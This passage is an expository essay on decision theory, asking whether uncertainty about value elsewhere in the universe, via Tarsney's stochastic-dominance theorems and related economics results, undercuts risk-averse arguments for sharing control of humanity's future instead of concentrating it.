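# Does uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe cancel risk-averse reasons for sharing control of the future?

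## What is being chosen, and how can its riskiness count against it?

Who should control humanity's long-term future is a question of political philosophy, but it is also a choice under uncertainty, because nobody knows what a given person or group would do with lasting power over most of the resources within human reach. Some people would presumably use it very well and others very badly. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of each option are uncertain, offers several rules for comparing such prospects, which differ in how much weight they give to bad possibilities relative to good ones. Under the more cautious rules, sharing control among many people can be the better choice even when its expected outcome is somewhat worse.

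Theorems in economics and philosophy challenge that argument. They suggest that an agent who cares about all the value in the universe, and is very unsure how much of it lies beyond human influence, must choose almost as if risk did not matter. If so, risk-averse reasons for sharing control might count for very little. Whether they do depends first on what those reasons are.

### Few controllers or many

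Controllers are the people or groups whose values determine what happens in the long-term future. Under concentrated control, one person or a small, like-minded group decides. Under pluralism, many people with differing values share control.

*The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes several ways power could become concentrated. A small group inside an AI company or a government might use AI to carry out a coup. Automation might move income from workers to the far smaller number of people who own capital. One country might come to dominate the rest. A coup could leave power with a handful of people, while rising inequality could leave it with a large and fairly mixed class of owners, so only the coup is a clear case of concentrated control.

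The main reason to call concentrated control a gamble is that a small random sample of people is more likely to be unrepresentative than a large one. Suppose that half of all people would use the future well and half would waste it, and that the value of the future is proportional to the share of power in good hands. A single controller picked at random then has an even chance of producing all of the possible value or none of it. With a hundred equally powerful controllers picked at random, the share of power in good hands still averages 50%, but it has about a 96% chance of falling between 40% and 60%.

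Forethought's model behaves like this over part of its range. In the model, a few controllers want to fill the universe with flourishing societies (the essay calls them bodhisattvas), a few rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, and the majority don't much mind what happens in distant galaxies. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of the two committed groups. If each committed type makes up one person in 10,000, a small set of controllers will probably contain neither, and each added controller raises the chance of including a bodhisattva. Once the set is large enough to contain some of each, adding more people reduces the variance without changing the expected value.

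So sharing control may raise the average, narrow the spread, or both, but only the narrowing gives a reason for sharing that depends on attitudes to risk. Whether sharing raises the average depends partly on how much groups with different moral views could gain from compromise and trade. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses those gains.

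Treating the people in control as random draws from humanity overstates how much a large group reduces risk if its members think alike. A hundred officials from one administration are not a random sample of humanity, and Forethought concedes that people who seize power together are likely to share a background. Variety in the controllers' values narrows the spread of possible outcomes, and adding more people helps only to the extent that it adds variety.

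### An example with stipulated numbers

Local value is the value of the future that the controllers shape. In a simple example, it is measured on a scale where 1 is the best local future, 0 is a future with no net value, and negative numbers are futures worse than nothing. Pluralism yields 0.3 for sure, while concentrated control yields 1 with probability 0.6 and −0.5 with probability 0.4.

These figures are illustrative, chosen so that two ways of deciding favour different options. Pluralism would not have a guaranteed result, and nobody has evidence that a small group would produce the best possible future 60% of the time. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. For concentrated control, this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4, and for pluralism it is 0.3. An agent who maximises expected value therefore picks concentrated control,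 while anyone who picks pluralism gives up, on average, a tenth of the value of the best local future in exchange for safety.

The running example gives concentrated control the higher mean because caution often requires no aversion to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case, due to Frank Jackson, in which a doctor is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If the cure scores 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of 0. A doctor with no aversion to risk would therefore prescribe A. If concentrated control were like drug B, pluralism could be defended without appealing to risk aversion, and a challenge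 to risk aversion wouldn't weaken that defence. Pluralism is harder to defend when concentrated control is better on average, as it is in the running example.

Some comparisons don't require any view about risk. One option first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of paying 10 and otherwise nothing dominates one with a 40% chance of paying 10 and otherwise nothing. Anyone who prefers more value to less has reason to take the dominant option. In the running example neither option dominates, so the choice depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Pluralism is certain to reach 0.3, while concentrated control has only a 60% chance of doing so. But concentrated control also has a 60% chance of reaching 0.5, or 0.9, and pluralism has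 no chance of reaching either.

### Two ways to be averse to risk

Being risk-averse about a good means, roughly, disliking spread in the amount of it you might get. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of someone who prefers 50 units for sure to an even chance of 25 or 75. The two options have the same average and differ only in spread. Decision theorists have two main ways to represent such a preference.

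The older one keeps expected utility theory, in which the agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. Utility need not equal value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even someone who judges outcomes purely by total welfare could let utility be any increasing function of that total. If the function is concave, so that each further unit of value adds less utility than the one before, the agent will prefer a sure amount of value to a gamble with the same expected value. A convenient concave function is u(x) = −exp(−ax), where x is the outcome's value and a larger a means more risk aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because adding the same sure amount to every outcome never changes the agent's choice.

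In the running example, an agent with a = 1 would regard concentrated control as equivalent to a sure local value of about 0.13, and so prefers pluralism. The switch from one option to the other comes at a value of a near 0.36. (Like the other calculations on the running example, these are illustrations and inherit its stipulated numbers.)

The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, keeps the utilities the same and changes their weights. This is easiest to see after calculating ordinary expected utility in a less familiar way. In Buchak's example, a trip to the beach is worth 2 if the weather is cold (probability 0.2), 3 if it is warm (0.4) and 6 if it is hot (0.4). Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives 4. Starting with the worst outcome and adding the possible gains gives the same total. The trip is certain to bring at least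 2, with a 0.8 chance of at least 1 more and a 0.4 chance of another 3 on top of that, so the total is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

Buchak's theory lets the agent transform the probabilities in that second sum. A risk function r assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each probability, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and never falls as the probability rises. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Then the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is

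REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as p² is, improvements that happen only in luckier cases get less weight than their probabilities, and the worst outcomes get more. With r(p) = p², the trip to the beach is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. Buchak calls an agent with a convex risk function risk-avoidant, to distinguish them from someone whose utility function is concave.

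An agent with r(p) = p² values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. *Risk Apportionment* (2017), a paper on the economic theory of risk, links power-function weights in general to the expected worst of repeated draws.

If utility equals value, two draws from concentrated control both give 1 with probability 0.36, and otherwise the worse draw is −0.5. The worse draw therefore averages 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04. Buchak's formula gives the same answer, since −0.5 + 0.36 × 1.5 = 0.04. Pluralism has only one possible result, so it stays at 0.3, and this agent picks it.

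The risk function r(p) = p² is not extreme by the only benchmark Buchak has offered. Mogensen (2022) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks it not unreasonable, though close to the limit, to care five times as much about the worse half of the consequences as about the better half. An agent with r(p) = p² cares three times as much. Less risk aversion is also enough to favour pluralism, since any risk function of the form pᵏ with k above roughly 1.23 does so.

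Convex risk functions also permit patterns of choice that expected utility rules out for any utility function over money, however concave. The standard evidence is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer 1 million dollars for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. Under expected utility, the first preference requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function satisfies both. An agent with r(p) = p², whose utility grows as the square root of money, has both preferences. Some theorists defend expected utility by counting regret as part of the outcome, so the paradox doesn't settle which theory is right.

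Buchak has applied the theory to a problem with the same structure as the choice of controllers. A donor has 200 dollars and two charities to choose from, and each 100 dollars given to either will do 1 or 2 units of good, depending on facts the donor doesn't know. If the two charities are equally likely to do well, someone who maximises expected value is indifferent between backing one and splitting the money. A risk-avoidant donor splits it, unless the charities succeed and fail in exactly the same circumstances, and the preference for splitting is stronger the less their successes overlap. The hedging case for pluralism is the same argument applied to values instead of charities. A large but like-minded group offers little protection because its members' values tend to succeed or fail together.

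### Risk aversion and the case for extinction

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) presents the best-known published model of risk-averse reasoning about the far future. Its conclusion is much more alarming than "share control". The paper's target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and improving the lives in it.

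Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. The probability of extinction in the next century starts at 1%. Giving to the Fund lowers it by one in 100,000, and giving to the Foundation raises it by the same amount. A long happy future, in which ten billion people live superbly for a billion years, has a probability of one in 100,000 and is worth 10¹⁹ units, where a unit is one year of such a life. A long miserable future has a probability of one in ten million and is worth −10¹⁹. Extinction within the century is worth 10⁴, and a catch-all middling future, which has nearly all the probability, is worth 10¹¹.

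The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value, adding about a billion units. But if the donor has the risk function pᵏ with k above 1.5, the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last. Pettigrew regards this as only moderate risk aversion. At k = 1.5, a birdwatcher who values every new species equally would be about indifferent between seeing 35 for sure and having an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

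The reversal happens because the risk function gives less weight to the best outcomes and more to the worst. At k = 1.5, the happy future's weight falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises from one in ten million to 1.5 in ten million. The happy future is a hundred times more probable, but the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight. Because the two futures are equal in size, survival looks like a bad bet. At k = 2, the miserable future gets around 2,000 times as much weight.

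Pettigrew finds that the ranking stays the same whatever the starting probability of extinction, and under a wide range of assumptions about how much the gifts achieve. It is more sensitive to other assumptions. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks first again if the happy future is made more than 2.5 times as valuable, but at k = 1.6 even an eightfold increase is not enough. At k = 1.5, the Fund also quickly regains first place if its money makes good long futures more likely relative to bad ones. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. Many readers will take the result as a refutation of the longtermist's theory of value, or of consequentialism (the view that only the goodness of outcomes determines what one ought to do), and Pettigrew stays agnostic about which conclusion to draw.

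The model bears on the choice of controllers more directly than its subject suggests. Pettigrew's example of how the miserable future might come about is a population enslaved to a small oligarchy. In the running example, the agent with r(p) = p² values concentrated control at 0.04, just above extinction, which counts as 0. If k rises to about 2.2, still within Buchak's range of reasonable attitudes, concentrated control ranks below extinction. Such an agent would prefer extinction to giving control of the future to a few people who would more likely than not use it perfectly. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt this much risk aversion about the far future. That doubt also applies to the case for pluralism, but only partly, because pluralism wins at much lower levels of risk aversion.

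### Whose attitude to risk?

So far the argument applies only to risk-averse agents. Someone who is risk-neutral, with r(p) = p, can still choose concentrated control. Pettigrew has a further argument, meant to apply to everyone, that starts with eight climbers roped together. Their leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch on which one fall would badly injure them all. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad injury would be, but three are too risk-averse to want to go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though the other five would take the risk.

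Buchak had earlier proposed that someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Pettigrew softens this principle and extends it to groups. When a decision might harm people, the chooser should combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected into a single risk function that gives extra weight to the cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor should choose cautiously on their behalf. The same premise would greatly strengthen the case for pluralism, because whoever decides who controls the future is choosing for everyone who comes after.

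Mogensen objects to the premise with an example. Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function p², so each values the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would much rather keep the 5. Total welfare is 10 without the flip and 11 with it, however the coin lands. Pettigrew's procedure merges the two risk functions and applies the result to total welfare. That total is certain to be higher with the flip, so the procedure recommends it, though neither person wants it. Because the procedure can override everyone's attitude to risk, it is hard to justify by appealing to respect for those attitudes.

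Pettigrew anticipates something like this, and replies that any plausible decision theory will prefer an option that is sure to produce more total good. Mogensen agrees that it will, if total good is all that matters. But the reason to defer to people's risk attitudes was that one should be able to justify a gamble to each person who bears it. Taking that reason seriously means adding up each person's own valuation of the gamble, which sometimes leads to choosing an option that is certain to be worse overall. Consequentialists, whom Pettigrew set out to address, can't accept that.

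Any choice about the long-run future affects who will exist, which creates another difficulty. If a person exists in only some of the possible outcomes, their welfare in the others is arguably undefined, and so is the value of the gamble to them. One could count only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for risk attitudes would have little bearing on the far future. Mogensen also tests an alternative that first values each possible population by its members' own risk-weighted prospects and then applies the risk function across populations. In one example, adding one person with a life worth living, and changing nothing else, lowers the score this method gives from 6.67 to about 4.6.

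*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a 2024 reply to Pettigrew in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, adds that present choices shape future people's risk attitudes as well as their identities. This applies especially to controllers, who may well influence how bold or cautious later generations become. The paper also argues that a risk-averse person might do better to reduce the dangers ahead than to avoid them by ending humanity. Pluralism, if it works as its supporters hope, would reduce those dangers, so one can accept this criticism of the argument for extinction and keep the argument for sharing control.

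These objections seriously weaken the idea that everyone must be cautious out of respect for the people affected. They don't undermine the more modest claim about agents who are themselves averse to risk in the total amount of value, or who think morality demands such aversion on other grounds. (Luc Bovens, for example, holds that someone deciding for another person may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be.) For such agents, the running example favours pluralism.

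But the calculations behind that verdict count only local value. Someone who cares about total value must also consider background value, which is all the value in the universe that the choice does not affect, and nobody knows how much of it there is. Buchak concedes a related point about charity. If the state of the world apart from one's gift is uncertain enough, and extreme possibilities are likely enough, the option with the higher expected value will stochastically dominate the hedge, and even a risk-avoidant donor should take it. In the running example, that option is concentrated control, so the verdict for pluralism may not hold once background value is counted.

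## How can uncertainty about distant value make a gamble the better option?

Adding the same uncertain amount of background value to both options doesn't change which one does more good on average, but it can change whether one stochastically dominates the other, because dominance depends on the chances of reaching each level of total value. If nobody knows how much background value there is, neither option guarantees any particular total. The cautious option then loses the guarantee that made it attractive, and the option with the higher expected value may give a better chance of reaching every total.

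### Two lives or one death

The standard illustration is the Basic Gamble, from the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019). You can do nothing, or you can take a risk that is equally likely to save two lives or to cause one death. All the lives have equal value and nothing else is at stake. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 lives, and doing nothing has an expected value of 0. When the choice is considered alone, neither option dominates. The gamble has an even chance of making things worse and doing nothing has no chance of it, so a cautious agent can reasonably refuse the gamble.

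Now add uncertain background value, measured in the same units. Let β be its probability density, so the area under β between two points is the probability that background value lies between them. If the agent does nothing, the density of total value is β. If the agent takes the gamble, the density of total value is the sum of two copies of β, each at half the height, with one shifted two units to the right (two lives saved) and the other shifted one unit to the left (one death). At x, this density is 0.5β(x − 2) + 0.5β(x + 1).

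Suppose, for example, that background value follows a Laplace distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 10 lives. A Laplace density peaks at the centre and falls off exponentially on both sides. The density at x is 1/(2s) × exp(−|x|/s), where s is the scale, so it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every s units away from the centre. This gives the following chances.

| Chance that total value is at least | Do nothing | Basic Gamble |
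|---|---|---|
| −20 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 40.9% | 43.5% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The gamble is ahead in every row, and it would be ahead in any other row one cared to add.

For any total x, the gamble can change whether the total value reaches x. It lifts the total to x or more if it succeeds and background value is less than two units below x, which has a probability of half the area under β between x − 2 and x. It drops the total below x if it fails and background value is less than one unit above x, which has a probability of half the area between x and x + 1. So the gamble gives a better chance of reaching x whenever the area between x − 2 and x is larger than the area between x and x + 1. If that is true for every x, the gamble dominates.

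When x is above the peak of the distribution, the wide strip is also taller, so it has more area. Below the peak, the density is rising, so the narrow strip is taller and might have more area. This can't happen if the density is continuous and never changes by more than a factor of 2 over an interval of length 3, the combined width of the strips. If m is the lowest density in that interval, the wide strip has an area of at least 2m. The narrow strip is at most 2m high and 1 wide, so its area is at most 2m. Because the density is continuous, the two areas can't both equal 2m, so the wide strip always has more area and the gamble dominates.

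A Laplace density changes by a factor of exp(3/s) over three units, which is less than 2 if s is above about 4.3. The gamble can be better even with a smaller s. An exact calculation, explained below, puts the threshold at about 2.1 lives, which is a modest amount of uncertainty for someone estimating the value of everything else in the universe.

Expected value matters here because a widely spread background is almost flat over any stretch of a few units. If β had the constant height h from x − 2 to x + 1, gambling would raise the chance of reaching x by 0.5 × 2h − 0.5 × h = 0.5h, which is the gamble's expected value multiplied by the density. The same is true of any other gamble on a flat stretch, however its outcomes are spread out, so a gamble with a positive expected value always raises the chance of reaching x there.

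The improvement is small. With a scale of 10 lives it never exceeds about 2.7 percentage points, and it shrinks as the background widens. But the gamble still dominates, because it improves the chance of reaching every total, however slightly. This matters even to an agent whose main concern is to avoid catastrophe. Although the gamble could make things worse, in the example above the chance of a total below −20 is 6.8% if the agent does nothing and 6.5% if the agent gambles. As Tarsney argues, whatever total someone might cite as a reason for doing nothing, the gamble is more likely to reach it. Expected utility theory (with any utility function that rises with value) and Buchak's theory both require agents to reject dominated options, and Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of how people ought to choose that doesn't.

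### Why the tails matter

Not every kind of uncertainty has this effect. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, a plain-language account of Tarsney's argument, uses an example that helps show what can go wrong. One option, Safe, makes one person happier. The other, Risky, has a 10% chance of making 20 people happier and otherwise achieves nothing. The total is the number of people the agent makes happier minus a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 19. Safe has no chance of a total above 0, while Risky has a 10% chance. The chances of a total above −1 are about 5% for Safe and 10% for Risky.

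Risky's advantage disappears at lower totals, however. The two options are equally likely to end above −10, and Safe is more likely to end above any lower total down to −19. Safe can't do worse than −18, while Risky ends at −19 nearly 5% of the time. Drawing from a wider range of numbers would only move this problem further down. Whenever background value has a worst possible level, the safe option guarantees a slightly better worst case than the gamble, so the gamble can't dominate. The problem goes away if the numbers have no limit and the extreme ones are likely enough.

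A normal distribution (a bell curve) has no worst value, but a normal background still doesn't make the gamble better for every risk-averse agent, because the factor by which its density changes over three units grows without limit as one moves away from the centre. Suppose background value were normal with a standard deviation of 10 lives. The Basic Gamble would give a better chance than doing nothing of reaching any total down to about 48 below the average, but a worse chance of reaching any lower total. The probability of ending up that low is less than one in a million, so it would hardly matter to most agents, but it would matter to a sufficiently risk-averse one. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, point out that if the background has thin tails, some agents with constant absolute risk aversion will still refuse a gamble that they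 would refuse without background uncertainty. For the Basic Gamble and a normal background, this is true of any such agent whose coefficient of risk aversion, *a*, is above roughly 0.48 per life, however wide the bell curve is.

The Laplace distribution is the borderline case. Its density changes by the same factor over every three-unit interval on either side of the peak. In distributions with heavier tails, this factor approaches 1 far from the peak. Tarsney's condition covers both cases because it requires the density's proportional rate of change to stay below some finite limit everywhere.

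### Tarsney's two theorems

The reasoning about strips works for any two options, O and P, with finitely many possible outcomes. For each level x of local value, let Δ(x) be the probability that O yields at least x minus the probability that P does. When O is the Basic Gamble and P is doing nothing, Δ is −0.5 between −1 and 0, because the gamble makes harm more likely. It is +0.5 between 0 and 2, and zero everywhere else. Let U (for upside) be the area between Δ and zero where Δ is positive, and D (for downside) the area where it is negative. Here U is 1 and D is 0.5. U − D always equals the expected value of O minus that of P.

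What Tarsney calls the Upper Bound Theorem gives a sufficient condition for dominance. Let R be the largest factor by which the background density changes over an interval as long as the range of Δ, which is usually the distance between the best and worst local outcomes. Then O stochastically dominates P if

U/D > R.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any total t, choosing O instead of P changes the chance of reaching t by

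∫ β(x) Δ(t − x) dx.

This is the sum of all the gains and losses in Δ, each weighted by the density of the background value at which it would matter. The weights differ by at most a factor of R, and in the worst case they are low where O is ahead and high where it is behind. If the lowest weight is m, the weighted gains are at least m × U and the weighted losses are at most R × m × D. So if U/D is greater than R, the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses, and since t could be any total, O dominates. In the Basic Gamble, U/D is 2 and the range is 3, which gives the earlier rule about a factor of 2 over an interval of length 3.

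Stretching the background distribution sideways without altering its shape makes its density flatter, and if its tails are exponential or heavier, R falls towards 1. Any option with the higher expected value has U/D above 1, so it will dominate with enough stretching. The stretching needn't be extreme. If the middle half of a Laplace distribution is ten times as wide as the range of local outcomes, R is about 1.15, so an upside 15% bigger than the downside is enough.

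The Lower Bound Theorem gives a necessary condition. Write Δ⁻ for the size of Δ where it is negative, and zero elsewhere. Then O dominates P only if the highest value of Δ is greater than the highest value, over all totals t, of

∫ β(y) Δ⁻(t − y) dy.

This integral is the amount by which O's disadvantages reduce the chance of reaching t. O's advantages have to make up for that reduction at every t. But the total weight under β is 1, so the advantages can never add more to the chance of reaching any total than the highest value of Δ, which is a probability. The size of the prize doesn't affect this limit. Making a prize a thousand times larger and a thousand times less likely keeps its expected value the same, but reduces the most it can add to the chance of reaching any total to a thousandth.

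The theorem therefore limits how far uncertainty can push an agent towards long shots. *Layman's Summary* gives Tarsney's rule of thumb for choosing between a sure amount of good and a small chance of a vast amount. The long shot probably dominates if its probability is greater than the sure amount divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. If the alternative is to save ten lives for certain, and the middle half of the background spans a billion lives, the threshold is around one in 100 million. In the revised version of August 2020, Tarsney renames the two results the Sufficiency Theorem and the Necessity Theorem but keeps their conditions the same.

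Tarsney also works out exact thresholds for a case with much less uncertainty. Background value has a Laplace distribution with 95% of its probability between −500 and +500 lives (a scale of about 166.9). Tarsney considers this implausibly narrow for anyone who cares about the whole universe, and chose it to show that even a little uncertainty can have a large effect. The gamble is a variant of the basic one that still has a 50% chance of causing one death, but now saves two lives with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. In a long-shot version, the prize is 2,000 lives instead of two. The table gives the value that p must exceed, along with Tarsney's results for a Cauchy distribution with the same 95% range but far heavier tails.

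| The gamble beats doing nothing | Prize of 2 lives | Prize of 2,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| in expected value, if p is above | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| by dominance with a Laplace background, if p is above | 0.25226 | 0.0030 |
| by dominance with a Cauchy background, if p is above | 0.25969 | 0.0095 |

With the ordinary prize, respecting dominance leaves the agent almost no freedom to be cautious. The only gambles that have the higher expected value and can still be refused are those with p between 0.25 and about 0.252. With the long shot, the agent has much more freedom, since p has to be twelve times as high for dominance as for expected value. Tarsney counts this in favour of dominance as a rule for making decisions, because maximising expected value would commit an agent to chasing minute chances of enormous prizes. (Concentrated control in the running example, with its 60% chance of success,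 is nothing like a long shot.)

The Cauchy figures show that heavier tails do not always make dominance easier. To have the same 95% range as the Laplace distribution, the Cauchy distribution must be more concentrated around its centre. Half of its probability lies within 39 lives of the centre, compared with 116 for the Laplace. Its density therefore drops more steeply just outside the centre, which makes dominance a little harder to achieve. Once the tails are at least exponential, dominance depends on how gently the density changes where it is steepest.

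### A suitable background always exists

The economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz discovered the same phenomenon independently. Their paper, *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2019), proves that if gambles X and Y have finite expected values and X has the higher one, then there is some random quantity Z, independent of both, such that X + Z first-order stochastically dominates Y + Z. If Z has a finite expected value, it can make one gamble dominate the other only if that gamble has the higher expected value.

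Their corollary extends this to any finite set of gambles with different expected values whose averages, variances and higher moments are all finite. A single background Z makes each gamble dominate all those with lower expected values. The proof uses the theorem to find, for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, a background that makes the better gamble dominant. The sum of these backgrounds works for every pair at once, because adding independent noise never undoes an existing dominance relation. An agent who faces this combined background and respects dominance must therefore rank the gambles by expected value.

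The theorem guarantees that a suitable background exists, but the construction tailors Z to the gambles in question, and the real uncertainty about value elsewhere might be quite different. Tarsney's result is more useful here because it applies to every sufficiently wide background with suitable tails.

The construction starts with normal noise and adds a random number of independent terms. There are n extra terms with probability (1 − ε)εⁿ, so there are none with probability 1 − ε. If the normal part is wide enough, ε can be as small as one likes. Most of the time, then, the background is just a bell curve, but the rare extra terms thicken the tails of the overall distribution.

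Pomatto and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins 12 dollars or loses 10. A background risk with a standard deviation of 3,525 dollars is enough to make accepting the flip dominant, and 99% of that background risk is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3,500 dollars. They consider this comparable to risks many people already bear, such as losing a job or changes in the value of their house. For a flip that wins 100 dollars or loses 50, a standard deviation of 4,551 dollars is enough.

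These figures are for one construction, and other backgrounds can have the same effect with far less spread. A Laplace background with a standard deviation of about 85 dollars is enough for the 12-dollar flip. The much larger figure arises because the construction stays so close to a bell curve.

### A simple test

The figure of 85 dollars comes from a test derived from the work of Mu and colleagues (Xiaosheng Mu and the same three economists). Their main theorem compares the riskiness of a gamble with the size of the background. Riskiness follows an index that Aumann and Serrano proposed in 2008. It is 1 divided by the value of a at which an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, whose utility is −exp(−ax), would be indifferent between taking the gamble and leaving it. The size of the background is 1 divided by the fastest proportional rate at which its density rises. If the gamble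 has a positive expected value and its riskiness is no greater than the size of the background, accepting it is dominant.

For a Laplace distribution, the size is simply the scale s. This leads to an exact rule. If background value has a Laplace distribution with scale s, a gamble X dominates a sure amount y exactly when

E[exp(−X/s)] ≤ exp(−y/s),

where E stands for the expected value of the expression in brackets.

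We only need to prove this for y = 0, because subtracting y from both options doesn't change which one dominates. Let G(t) be the probability that background value is at most t. If the agent declines the gamble, G(t) is also the probability that total value is at most t. If the agent accepts, that probability is the average of G(t − X) over the gamble's possible outcomes X. Accepting is dominant if this average is never greater than G(t).

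Below the peak, G(t) = ½ exp(t/s). For totals t so low that every t − X also lies below the peak, the average of G(t − X) is therefore G(t) multiplied by E[exp(−X/s)]. If E[exp(−X/s)] is greater than 1, the gamble makes very low totals more likely and can't dominate, so the condition is necessary.

The condition is also sufficient. If u stands for exp(t/s), then G is u/2 when u is at most 1, and 1 − 1/(2u) when u is larger. G rises at a constant slope and then flattens out, so it is a concave function of u. Accepting the gamble multiplies u by the random factor exp(−X/s), whose average is at most 1. The average of a concave function's values is never more than its value at the average. Since G also rises with u, the average of G(t − X) is at most G(t) for every t, and accepting is dominant. The general proof by Mu and colleagues is similar. They treat G as a person's utility function and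 ask how risk-averse that person would be.

Tarsney's thresholds provide a check. For the variant with a prize of two lives, the condition is

0.5 exp(1/s) + (0.5 − p) + p exp(−2/s) ≤ 1,

which rearranges to

p ≥ 0.5 × (exp(1/s) − 1) / (1 − exp(−2/s)).

With s = 166.9, the right-hand side is 0.25226. Replacing the 2 with 2,000 gives 0.0030047. Both match Tarsney's figures, which come from a direct comparison of the two distributions. For the original Basic Gamble, the test gives the threshold of about 2.1 lives mentioned earlier.

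The function −exp(−x/s) is the utility function of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion a = 1/s. Given a Laplace background, a gamble therefore dominates a sure amount exactly when this one moderately cautious agent would take the gamble with no background. As s grows, a approaches zero and the agent comes closer to maximising expected value. In the running example, the switch from pluralism to concentrated control comes when a is about 0.36, which corresponds to a scale s of about 2.8 times the value of the best local future.

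Comparing a gamble with a sure amount is a special case, and real pluralism would carry risks too. Against a sure amount, only the lower tail of the background matters, because a gamble with a higher expected value must have some outcome better than the sure amount, which makes it more likely to reach the very highest totals. If both options are risky, the upper tail matters too. The option with the lower expected value might have a small chance of the best outcome, and if the background's upper tail were thin, that option could still be more likely to reach the very highest totals. Mu and colleagues prove that the option with the higher expected value also dominates in this case if the background's density changes slowly enough in both directions. How slowly it must change depends on the two gambles.

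Hardly anyone seems to choose in line with these results, at least with money. In a survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was over 10 million dollars, turned down a hypothetical coin flip to win 550 dollars or lose 500. Accepting that flip is dominant with a Laplace background whose standard deviation is at least 7,785 dollars. An investor with 100,000 dollars in a fund that tracks the American stock market can expect a standard deviation of around 15,000 dollars over a year. People probably consider such bets separately from the other risks they face, which leaves open whether they would do better to take everything into account.

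### What the results assume

To apply any of this to background value, one has to make four assumptions about it.

- Background value is independent of the choice. Its probabilities must be the same whichever option the agent takes, and also the same whether the chosen option turns out well or badly. Both half-sized copies of β have the same shape only because of this. If a good local outcome were evidence of good outcomes elsewhere, the copies would differ and the proofs would no longer apply.
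- Background value adds to local value. Saving two lives must improve the total by the same amount whether the rest of the universe is wonderful or dreadful. Someone who cared about average welfare instead of total welfare would reject this, since two extra lives barely move the average in a crowded universe.
- The tails are heavy enough, meaning exponential or heavier. Against a sure alternative, the lower tail is the one that counts.
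- The distribution is wide in comparison with the stakes. A scale of a few lives is ample for the Basic Gamble, but when the choice concerns humanity's entire future, the relevant unit is the value of the best local future, and the background has to be uncertain on that scale.

The argument is addressed to someone who cares how much good there is in total, and *Layman's Summary* cautions that it may not apply to those who care about the difference they personally make. Tarsney also assumes that the agent can assign a precise probability to every relevant possibility, including those in the far tails of the distribution of background value, where there is the least evidence.

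## Which kinds of risk aversion are overridden, and how much uncertainty does it take?

In the running example, concentrated control has the higher expected value, so it will dominate pluralism if background value is uncertain enough and has heavy enough tails. For a Laplace background, the test derived above gives the exact amount. Compared with pluralism's sure 0.3, concentrated control gains 0.7 with probability 0.6 and loses 0.8 with probability 0.4. It therefore dominates when

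0.6 × exp(−0.7/s) + 0.4 × exp(0.8/s) ≤ 1,

where s is the scale of the background and the unit is the value of the best local future.

### Thresholds for the running example

At a scale of 1, the left side is about 1.19, so concentrated control doesn't dominate. It makes very bad totals more likely, with a 6.0% chance of a total below −2, compared with 5.0% under pluralism. But it also makes very good totals more likely, with a 12.7% chance of reaching 2, compared with 9.1%. An agent can reasonably choose either option, depending on how much they care about each end of the distribution.

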